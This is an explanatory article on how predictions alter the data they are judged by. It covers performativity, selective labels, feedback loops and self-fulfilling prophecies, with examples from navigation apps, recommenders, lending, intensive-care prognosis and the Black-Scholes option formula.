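# Performativity, algorithmic confounding and feedback loops: what the terms mean and when they are interchangeable

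## How a prediction can alter the data it is judged by

Predictions about people often change the outcomes they predict, or change which outcomes are recorded. Sociologists, economists, philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each named this effect. Their terms include self-fulfilling prophecy, performativity, algorithmic confounding and feedback loop, and writers often use them interchangeably. People usually judge a prediction by comparing it with what happens next. That comparison is a fair test only if the outcome, and the record of it, would have been the same without the prediction.

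Suppose a concert ends and many drivers ask a navigation app for the fastest way home. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so the app ranks a small country road first. So many drivers take it that it jams and is no longer the fastest route. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* partly because nobody in it cheats; every driver follows advice that looked good at the time.

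It is harder to establish how much real apps concentrate traffic, and the best evidence comes from simulation. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) fed routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow the advice from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. In heavy traffic with everyone following, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the service. Although traffic became more concentrated in all three cities, the effect on carbon emissions varied. At full adoption, some services still cut emissions by about a fifth in Milan, while several in Rome pushed them above the level with no app. The researchers did not measure whether the promised travel times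 came true, which is needed to judge the predictions.

YouTube says that its recommendation system learns from clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes, and that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or searches do. Much of what the system learns from is therefore people's responses to its own earlier recommendations. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) says more generally that a recommender gets feedback only on items that the previous version recommended. Such feedback doesn't show whether a viewer would have loved a video that wasn't recommended.

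The effect can be large. When YouTube first added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations in 2012, views immediately dropped by 20%. The drop came from a change in which videos people were shown, since their tastes presumably did not change overnight.

### The stages of a prediction

Both examples go through the same stages, as do lending and policing. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) represents the process as a chain of blocks, as in control engineering, and classifies loops into five kinds according to which block a decision affects. A coarser division into seven stages is enough to compare most cases.

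| Stage | Navigation app | Video site | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population: everyone the predictions could concern | Drivers on the road network | Viewers, with all the videos they might watch | Possible borrowers |
| Record: the data actually collected | Times of past trips | Clicks, watch time, survey answers | Applications, plus repayments on loans granted |
| Model: a rule fitted to the record | Estimates minutes per route | Estimates interest in each video | Estimates the chance of repayment |
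| Prediction: the model's output for one case | This road takes 20 minutes | This viewer will watch this video | This applicant will probably repay |
| Decision: what someone does with it | The driver picks a road | The site picks what to show | The lender approves, refuses or sets a rate |
| Outcome: what then happens | The trip takes some time | The viewer watches or scrolls past | The borrower repays or defaults |
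| Retraining: fitting the model again | On newer trips | On newer clicks | On newer repayments |

Prediction and decision have separate rows because different people can be responsible for them. The app's operator predicts and the driver decides, whereas the video site does both. Separating them also makes it clear that a prediction changes nothing if nobody acts on it.

A decision can disturb the data at two points in this chain. It can change the outcome itself. A lender who expects a default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A decision can also determine whether the outcome is recorded at all. A refused applicant might well have repaid, but without a loan nobody finds out. Researchers call the second problem selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning word for an outcome in the data). Pagan and colleagues classify the two mechanisms separately,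 even though a single lending decision can cause both.

### Distribution shift

In statistics, a distribution is the relative frequency of each combination of characteristics and outcomes. Anyone who fits a model to old data and uses it on new cases assumes that the distribution has stayed roughly the same. Distribution shift is a change that breaks this assumption. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts by what has changed. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of incoming cases, and label shift is a change in how common each outcome is. Concept shift is a change in the relation between characteristics and outcomes, so that the same characteristics now go with a different outcome. The country road after the concert is an example of concept shift, since the same road at the same hour now takes much longer to drive.

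None of these categories specifies what caused the shift, but the cause is needed to tell the terms apart. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate the difference with hospitals. An ageing population changes which patients arrive, whether or not the hospital uses a model. This shift is called "exogenous" because it comes from outside. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission can also cause a shift. Staff follow up with the flagged patients, fewer of them come back, and the old link between their symptoms and readmission weakens. This shift is "endogenous" because the use of the model caused it.

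Real data usually contains some of each. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture down directly. If $\theta$ is the model in use, the data at time $t$ has the distribution

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that moves for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At $\alpha_t = 0$ the model's use accounts for all of the shift, and at $\alpha_t = 1$ for none of it. They prove, under smoothness assumptions, that retraining on the latest data keeps up reasonably well as long as the outside part moves slowly and the responsive part does not react too sharply. If the outside part jumps around, yesterday's data is a poor guide and retraining lags behind.

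In practice, the operator does not know $\alpha_t$. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that standard monitoring tools can detect a change in the data but cannot identify its cause. They propose an experiment that divides incoming cases into groups, gives each group a prediction fixed in advance regardless of the evidence, and later swaps the predictions between groups. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, that prediction probably caused the increase. The method worked on synthetic data, with false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs, but it worked less well as more of the cases went to an ordinary model instead. Its drawback is that some people get a prediction that has nothing to do with them, which a video site could accept but a hospital probably would not.

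### When only the record changes

The navigation app changed the outcome itself by causing the road to fill up, which a bystander with a stopwatch could have confirmed. With selective labels, a model can go badly wrong even if the world it describes does not change.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, described here in terms of lending. Applicants come in two types, coded $x=-1$ (90% of them) and $x=+1$ (10%), and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and a ceiling $B$, and it estimates the probability of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The lender approves applicants with $\theta x \geq 0$.

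Suppose the lender starts with a small positive $\theta$. Only the $+1$ applicants get loans, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans pushes $\theta$ as high as it can go, because a higher $\theta$ fits their repayments better and there is no data on the other type to offset this. With a ceiling of 5, the model now gives the approved type a 99% chance of repaying and the refused type less than 1%. If the lender had seen everyone's repayments, the best fit would have been $\theta = 0$, which treats the two types alike. The population never changed. Worse, the lender's results look excellent, because every loan it made was repaid.

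The example is contrived, because a one-number model cannot represent everybody repaying. It shows that the error can be as large as the model allows, but not how large it usually is. It also shows that a model can distort the data it is judged by without changing any outcomes.

Whether the video site's prediction changes the outcome or only the record depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe recommendations as potentially self-fulfilling: the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, and the visitor is more likely to click. If the target is the click, the outcome has changed. If the target is what the visitor likes, perhaps only the record has changed, and it now contains a click on this video and no information about the others. Pagan and colleagues make a similar distinction.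 The site's suggestions affect viewing time even if the viewer's interests stay the same, and a change in those interests is a separate effect. A lot of disagreement about recommendation systems seems to come from people who have different targets in mind.

### Four questions

The following questions separate the terms better than any one-line definition.

1. Does the outcome itself change, or only which outcomes reach the record? For the concert traffic it is the outcome, and for the lender above only the record. Both can happen at once. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, study fraud detection at the opening of bank accounts and treat distribution shift and selective labels as two different biases that a model can bring into its data.

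2. Does the altered data return to the model? Pagan and colleagues insist on this for anything called a loop: a decision that changes an outcome closes no loop until someone uses that outcome again, for instance in retraining. In the simulations of Italian cities the simulated jams never reached the navigation services, so there was crowding without a loop. An app that reads live traffic does have one, and its speed matters. Krall (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, models drivers who respond to slightly outdated traffic reports and finds that past a critical delay the flow becomes unstable. The waiting time varies enormously between fields. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring model.

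3. Does the outcome move towards the prediction or away from it? The app's prediction defeated itself. Fybish and Susnjak's example of the opposite is grim: a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The direction need not be the same in a trial as in full use. A handful of test users cannot fill a road, so the "fastest route" may hold up well in a pilot and fail at launch. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, treat as the worst case one in which the test sample bears the predictions out and the wider population refutes them, and they derive limits on the resulting error from the share of test users who changed their behaviour. Where only the record changes, the question has no proper answer. The lender's data appeared to confirm the model, but no borrower's behaviour had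 moved in either direction.

4. What carries the effect: belief in a published statement, a decision based on it, or people's strategic reaction? An economic forecast works by belief, when businesses read it and adjust their plans. The readmission model works through staff decisions, and the patient need never hear of it. A strategic reaction is a change people make in order to get a better decision, like the patient in Fybish and Susnjak who exaggerates symptoms to qualify for extra follow-up care. The navigation app sits awkwardly between belief and decision, because each driver believes the estimate and then acts on it alone. What it clearly lacks is gaming, since no driver tries to fool the app.

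The choice of term matters because each suggests a different remedy. Someone who diagnoses distribution shift will retrain on newer data. This can help when a population is ageing, but not in the case of Valdrighi and colleagues' lender, whose newer data is missing the same outcomes as the old. Someone who diagnoses algorithmic confounding, meaning that patterns produced by the recording system are mistaken for facts about people, will try to collect the missing outcomes. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, did something of this sort on a short-video platform by having a language model propose topics that a viewer had not watched before. Reweighting the old log cannot recover an outcome that nobody observed, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Someone who diagnoses a feedback loop will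 change how the output returns to the system. In Krall's model, it can be enough to average the delayed traffic reports over a longer period or to have fewer drivers follow them. Someone who diagnoses performativity first has to ask whether the influence is unwelcome. If a hospital flags a patient as likely to be readmitted and then intervenes to prevent it, the prediction turns out wrong, but its influence was beneficial.

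## Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The best-known term for a prediction that changes its own outcome, "self-fulfilling prophecy", comes from sociology. Merton (1948) explained it with the example of an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and holds much of its money in a form it can pay out quickly. Then a rumour spreads that it cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails within two days.

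Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The rumour fits this definition because it was false when it began. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would simply have been accurate. Such beliefs are hard to dislodge because they become true. Whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right from the start.

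Merton's main concern was race. White union members excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, so some did break strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it is the right kind of evidence because it shows what happened once unions stopped acting on the belief.

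We can't always say whether a belief was false at first. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore requires the belief to be false or arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Biggs also adds a condition that Merton only implies. At least some of the people involved must wrongly think that the belief merely reflected reality. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so it is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

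Most people who write about prediction models have dropped both conditions. They call a prediction self-fulfilling if using it moves the outcome towards what was predicted, whether or not the prediction was false to begin with, and self-defeating if using it moves the outcome away. Merton mentioned self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he called them the "suicidal prophecy".

Two terms from philosophy cover both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect", from 1957, is the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. Roger Buck's 1963 article *Reflexive Predictions* calls a prediction reflexive, roughly, if spreading it changes whether it comes true. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, complained that writers had since applied Buck's term to quite distinct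 phenomena. Writers also disagreed about whether such predictions occur only in human affairs. Merton thought they did, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied with the example of a fire-control system, a machine for aiming guns that "obeys only natural laws". The comet differs from Merton's bank because nothing receives the prediction and acts on it, but a machine can do that as well as a person can.

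### Can a published forecast still be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the same effect twenty years before Merton's article. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, his 1928 thesis argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce a valid forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The news reports that oil will cost $20 more next week, buyers rush in, and the price rises past the forecast. The forecaster could try to allow for this reaction, but buyers would react differently to the revised forecast, and it is not obvious that this cycle ever ends.

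Two papers from 1954 showed that it can end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, which may. Let $p$ be the published forecast and $R(p)$ the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if

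$$p = R(p).$$

If $R$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one such $p$ exists. The gap $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p=0$ or positive at $p=1$, and since it changes without jumps, it must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Simon illustrated this with a drawing in which a pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

Suppose, for instance, that a candidate would win 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so publishing a forecast $p$ leads to a vote share of

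$$R(p) = 0.40 + 0.2p.$$

Suppose the result is $0.40 + 0.2p$ when a pollster publishes the forecast $p$. If the pollster publishes the accurate private figure, 0.48, the result is 0.496. To publish a forecast that matches the result, the pollster has to solve $p = 0.40 + 0.2p$, which gives $p = 0.50$.

The correct public forecast is therefore a number that would have been wrong if the pollster had kept it private. This is close to Merton's original sense of a self-fulfilling prophecy, except that this pollster knows that publishing the forecast changes the result. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on the number as well as on the voters. The same voters move the result away from a forecast of 48% but towards a forecast of 50% or 60%. With the 60% forecast, the result only reaches 52%, so a forecast can move the outcome closer to itself and still be badly wrong.

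The argument fails if $R$ has a jump. Imagine supporters who stay at home when they hear that their candidate is winning and turn out in force when they hear the opposite:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.6 & \text{if } p < 0.5, \\ 0.4 & \text{if } p \geq 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Suppose any election forecast below 50% leads to a result of 60%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to 40%. Then no single-number forecast can be correct. A real electorate would probably respond more gradually, because voters don't all change their minds at the same figure. But institutions often have sharp thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff. Near that cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

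### Finding the correct forecast, and whether to want it

Even where $R$ is continuous, the theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know $R$, including how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. In the first election example, trial and error would work if the same voters could react repeatedly. Publishing each result as the next forecast gives 48%, 49.6%, 49.92% and so on, approaching 50%. But this depends on a mild reaction. If voters moved 1.5 points against the forecast for every point it differed from 50%, the same procedure would go from 48% to 53% to 45.5%, moving further from 50% each time.

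In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of markets under uncertainty. He showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. So the 1954 result refutes the claim that a forecast's influence on events is enough to make correct forecasts impossible, but it doesn't show that economists can make them.

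There can also be several correct forecasts. Let $p$ now be the predicted share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose that $R(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both exactly right, because nobody withdraws if depositors read that nobody will, and everyone withdraws if they read that everyone will. A forecast of 50% is also exactly right, though a small error there would grow. Accuracy alone gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast in which the bank survives.

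Perdomo uses newer mathematics to study the question that Morgenstern and Simon asked, which also underlies the Lucas critique in macroeconomics, and shows how to find valid predictions even when $R$ jumps. Perdomo assumes that a prediction can change the outcome but not the person's existing characteristics. For example, a forecast of heart disease may lead to treatment, but it doesn't change the patient's age or smoking history. Perdomo also requires predictions to be calibrated. If a model gives many people a 30% chance of an event, the event should happen to about 30% of them. Multicalibration, a stricter version, requires this within many subgroups as well.

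An algorithm first makes predictions one case at a time, adjusting its rule after each outcome so that the errors cancel out, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction. After $n$ cases, the forecaster keeps all $n$ versions of the rule and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Choosing the rule at random removes the need for the continuity assumed in 1954.

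Suppose the pollster in the election with a jump tosses a coin to decide whether to publish slightly less or slightly more than 50%. The average forecast is 50%, and so is the average result, since 60% and 40% are equally likely. This is a weaker kind of correctness than Simon's, because each individual forecast is still wrong by about ten points. Anyone who checked the forecasts just below 50% separately from those just above it would notice the error. Perdomo's guarantee for such cases covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, which cannot separate two nearly identical numbers. It also applies only to averages over many similar cases, which a school or hospital has but a single election does not.

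Perdomo then shows that a calibrated prediction can be as bad as possible. Suppose that an event becomes one percentage point more likely than predicted when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely when it is higher. Mixing forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above it gives calibrated predictions, but they are no more informative than a coin toss. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any predictor can do here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01. The calibrated predictor still looks optimal on the data that its own use produces, which is called performative stability. A forecast of 100% would have the same low error as one of 0%, but the event would happen 99% of the time. If the event is a student dropping out, the school should care a great deal which of these two forecasts it uses, but it can't choose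 between them based on accuracy.

### Medical forecasts and the treatment they trigger

When doctors withdraw treatment because of a mortality forecast, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that this problem can arise even when the initial prediction is accurate.

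The main example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare people unnecessary side effects, so it reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds it from the people who would benefit most.

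In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, and the model correctly predicts this. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with slow-growing tumours still receive radiotherapy, which makes no difference to them, and their survival stays at 60%. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, and their survival falls to 20%. Survival across the hospital falls from 50% to 40%.

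Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the model's harm has widened the gap between the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. In simulations where the treatment helped on average, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

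A higher AUC can also accompany better care. If a hospital used to treat everyone and a model leads it to stop giving a harmful treatment to low-risk patients, those patients do better and the AUC can rise. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

A calibration check would have flagged the model in the radiotherapy example, since it predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. In their setting, a model that stays calibrated is therefore useless for treatment decisions, and a model that changes outcomes loses its calibration whether it helps or harms patients.

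This makes retraining a poor remedy. If the hospital refits the model after the change, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It will be calibrated under the new policy, and the hospital will continue to withhold treatment that would have doubled these patients' chances of survival.

The proof covers a simple setting, with two types of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model gives several types of patients the same prediction, it could stay calibrated because improvements for some cancel out harm to others. That would weaken the claim that a calibrated model has changed nothing, but it would also make calibration an even less reliable sign of safety.

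Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same danger in intensive care. In their hypothetical example, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 0% for similar patients. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of them in the meantime, but the hospital has no evidence of this because it stopped offering them ECMO. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

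Their opposite example works like the readmission model. After a warning of dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The warning then looks wrong, so a hospital that judges the model by its accuracy might switch it off because its warnings led to successful treatment. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, propose storing each forecast together with the treatment rule and the action that followed, so that later analysts can see that someone intervened. Analysts still cannot determine from the log alone what would have happened without the intervention.

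That missing information is especially important after cardiac arrest. Many patients are in a coma when they reach intensive care, and if doctors see no chance of awakening, most families choose to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients at one American hospital, 1,650 of whom died after such a withdrawal. Nobody can establish whether any particular one of these patients would have woken up, whereas an auditor could have found that the rumour about Merton's bank was false by examining its books before the run.

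As with the video site, the choice of target matters. Withdrawing treatment changes the outcome if the model predicts death in hospital, but hides it if the model predicts recovery with continued treatment, which is a case of selective labels. Medical researchers often supply the missing outcome by assuming that the doctors were right and recording patients whose treatment was withdrawn as unable to recover. A model trained on such data may learn to predict when doctors withdrew treatment. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) raises this concern about predicting deaths in neurological intensive care.

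Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten ways of handling patients whose outcomes were unknown, some of which used estimates from a panel of 38 experts. The resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. Testing the models on known outcomes could not show which predictions were more accurate for these patients.

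Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found a similar split among 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, the outcome of interest was unknown because doctors had withdrawn treatment or the patient had another fatal complication. Two neural networks had almost the same AUC on the remaining patients, 0.882 and 0.884. The first, trained only on patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom recovered, was much more optimistic than the experts about the unknown cases, differing from their average estimate by 41 percentage points on average. The second, also trained on expert estimates, differed by only 5 points, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were far less accurate. Its agreement with the experts also doesn't prove it right about the unknown cases, since the experts may share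 the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of doctors can use the model. Comparing the groups' patients shows whether access improves outcomes on average, even if no one knows what would have happened to each patient otherwise. Balcarcel and colleagues support such trials but point out that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatment may have changed.

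## Performativity in philosophy and the sociology of economics

Sociologists took the word "performativity" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who was writing about sentences, not forecasts. His *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) begins by separating constative utterances from performative ones. A constative utterance, such as "The door is open", describes something and is either true or false. A performative utterance, said in the right circumstances, carries out an act instead of describing one. For example, saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes the bet. A performative can't be false, but it can fail, as when someone with no authority to marry people pronounces a couple married.

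Austin then gave up the distinction in the same book. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, explains why. Anyone who says that the door is open is also doing something, such as informing or reminding a listener, so constatives are performatives too. Austin replaced the two kinds of utterance with three acts a speaker can perform with the same words. Suppose an epidemiologist says that the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. The locutionary act is saying words with that meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, which depends on shared conventions, so the same sentence can be a warning to a minister and a scientific claim in a journal. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as people staying at home.

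Most of the predictions described so far change outcomes through perlocutionary effects. For example, a navigation app's announcement of a traffic jam does not itself create the jam. A lender's decision can involve both of the last two acts, since telling an applicant "we refuse your application" is the refusal, while a default caused by a high interest rate is a later effect.

### Economics as part of the economy

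In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word to economics, claiming that the discipline "performs, shapes and formats the economy" rather than merely observing it. He used "economics" broadly, to include accounting and marketing as well as academic theory.

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, explains performativity through the equipment that markets need. Before traders in nineteenth-century Chicago could buy and sell unharvested wheat, "No. 2 white winter wheat" had to mean something definite. That took scales, inspectors and huge grain elevators that mixed different farmers' crops. Callon claims that economic ideas can be part of this equipment. Sometimes economics shapes an economy much more directly, as when Chilean economists who had trained with Milton Friedman and his Chicago colleagues rebuilt their country's economy on free-market lines under General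 Pinochet.

The claim of performativity covers both a military government's economic policy and a trader looking up a number, so it needs subdividing. MacKenzie distinguishes four kinds of performativity. The second is a special case of the first, the third is a special case of the second, and the fourth is the opposite of the third.

| Kind | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the economy use a piece of economics | Officials use game theory to design an auction |
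| Effective | Its use makes a difference | Option theory helps persuade regulators that options are not gambling |
| Barnesian | Its use makes the economy more like the theory | Index funds lead more investors to hold the same mix of shares, as one theory had predicted |
| Counterperformativity | Its use makes the economy less like the theory | A trading strategy based on option theory worsens a crash that the theory treats as practically impossible |

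The third kind is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied facts that depend on people accepting them. For example, a metal disc is money because people treat it as money.

It is easy to observe that people use a theory but much harder to show that its use changes the outcome. Game theory had a celebrated role in American auctions of radio spectrum, but MacKenzie cites critics who suggest that the results would have been much the same without it. If they are right, the auctions show only generic performativity. Ortmann objects that the line between generic and effective performativity is unclear, because traders are part of the market and any change in their methods is already a change in the market. That is true, but one workable way to draw the line, based on the auction example, is to count only a different result as an "effect", and not just a different procedure.

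Barnesian performativity closely resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but MacKenzie gives two reasons for not using the older term. First, depositors in Merton's bank-run example had to believe the rumour about their bank, whereas a model built into software or an office routine can move prices even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. Second, Merton's term suggests that the original belief was false or arbitrary, which MacKenzie does not want to say about the theory in his main example.

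### The option-pricing formula

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist, reached the same result by a different method. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, also opened in 1973.

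A simplified case shows the reasoning behind the formula. A share costs \$100 today and will be worth either \$110 or \$90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for \$100 will be worth either \$10 or nothing. Suppose someone buys half a share with \$5 of their own money and \$45 of borrowed money. If the share rises, their half is worth \$55, so they repay \$45 and keep \$10. If it falls, their half is worth \$45, so they repay it all and keep nothing. The option pays the same amounts, so it should also cost \$5, however likely the share is to rise. At any other price, a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a riskless profit, which is called arbitrage.

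Black, Scholes and Merton extended this argument to share prices that move continuously, with the trader constantly adjusting the number of shares held. For an option that can be exercised only on its final date, on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2),$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

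Here $S$ is the share price, $K$ the fixed price in the contract, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the interest rate on a safe loan, and $N(x)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A trader can look up all the inputs except $\sigma$, the volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates. With the share price and the fixed price both at \$100, three months left and no interest, the formula gives \$3.99 for a volatility of 20% and \$5.98 for 30%.

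Traders can also use the model to calculate volatility from an option's price. If that option sells for \$5.98, its "implied volatility" is 30%. A share has only one volatility, so every option on it with the same final date should have the same implied volatility, whatever its fixed price. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls this the model's key econometric test.

The formula assumes that trading is free, that anyone can borrow at the safe rate, and that selling borrowed shares carries no penalty. MacKenzie says these assumptions were wildly unrealistic in 1973. The formula also assumes that share prices follow a log-normal random walk, in which sudden enormous falls are practically impossible.

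Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices. According to the University of Turku's *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023), electronic calculators could do the same job, but entering the numbers took too long on a busy trading floor. In the floor's macho culture, using the sheets was at first frowned on. Traders who did use them looked for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, say 35% and 25%. They sold the first, which was relatively expensive, and bought the second. Enough trades of this kind push the two prices closer to what the Black-Scholes formula requires and remove the discrepancies that an economist would look for when testing the formula.

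### How well prices matched

Black and Scholes first tested their formula on the diaries of a New York options broker and found that it fit only approximately, and that sellers generally got favourable prices. When the Chicago exchange opened, Scholes's student Dan Galai found larger deviations there than in New York. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a summary of the main historical study of the exchange, puts the prices of early call options at perhaps 30 to 40% above their theoretical value.

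MacKenzie reports that the discrepancies had become economically insignificant by the second half of the 1970s. Mark Rubinstein, an economist who had traded options, tested the exchange's records from 1976 to 1978 and found a good fit by the standards of social science. By 1986, typical deviations were below 1% for options on share indices, according to Athenarium's summary. These figures all suggest that the discrepancies shrank, though they don't form a single series because index options did not exist in the 1970s.

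They are also less exact than they look. In one of Rubinstein's examples, Polaroid's share price apparently stayed at \$37.50 while the same option traded at \$3.25, \$3.375 and \$3.50, a range of almost 8%. Rubinstein had to use weighted averages, and he left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when trading was often most frantic.

The formula also affected regulation and the reputation of options. American rules limited how much traders could borrow to buy shares, but regulators exempted options dealers whose shareholdings stayed close to the amount the model prescribed to cancel out their risk. Those dealers could then borrow the full price of the shares, as the model assumed. The exchange's lawyer also credited the model with ending official suspicion that options were a form of gambling, which helped the market to grow.

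On 19 October 1987, the American stock market crashed. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% that day, and futures on the S&P 500 index (contracts to buy or sell it at a later date) lost 29%. Under the formula's assumption about share prices, a fall this large in the futures had a probability of about $10^{-160}$. Option prices have matched the formula less closely since. Implied volatility now typically varies with the fixed price and is highest for options that protect their holders against a steep fall, a pattern traders call the volatility skew.

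MacKenzie considers whether option theory helped to cause the crash. Many investment funds used "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory, to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. The theory assumes that a trade does not affect the market price, but many large funds selling at once can affect it. This would be counterperformativity, although MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much the strategy contributed to the crash.
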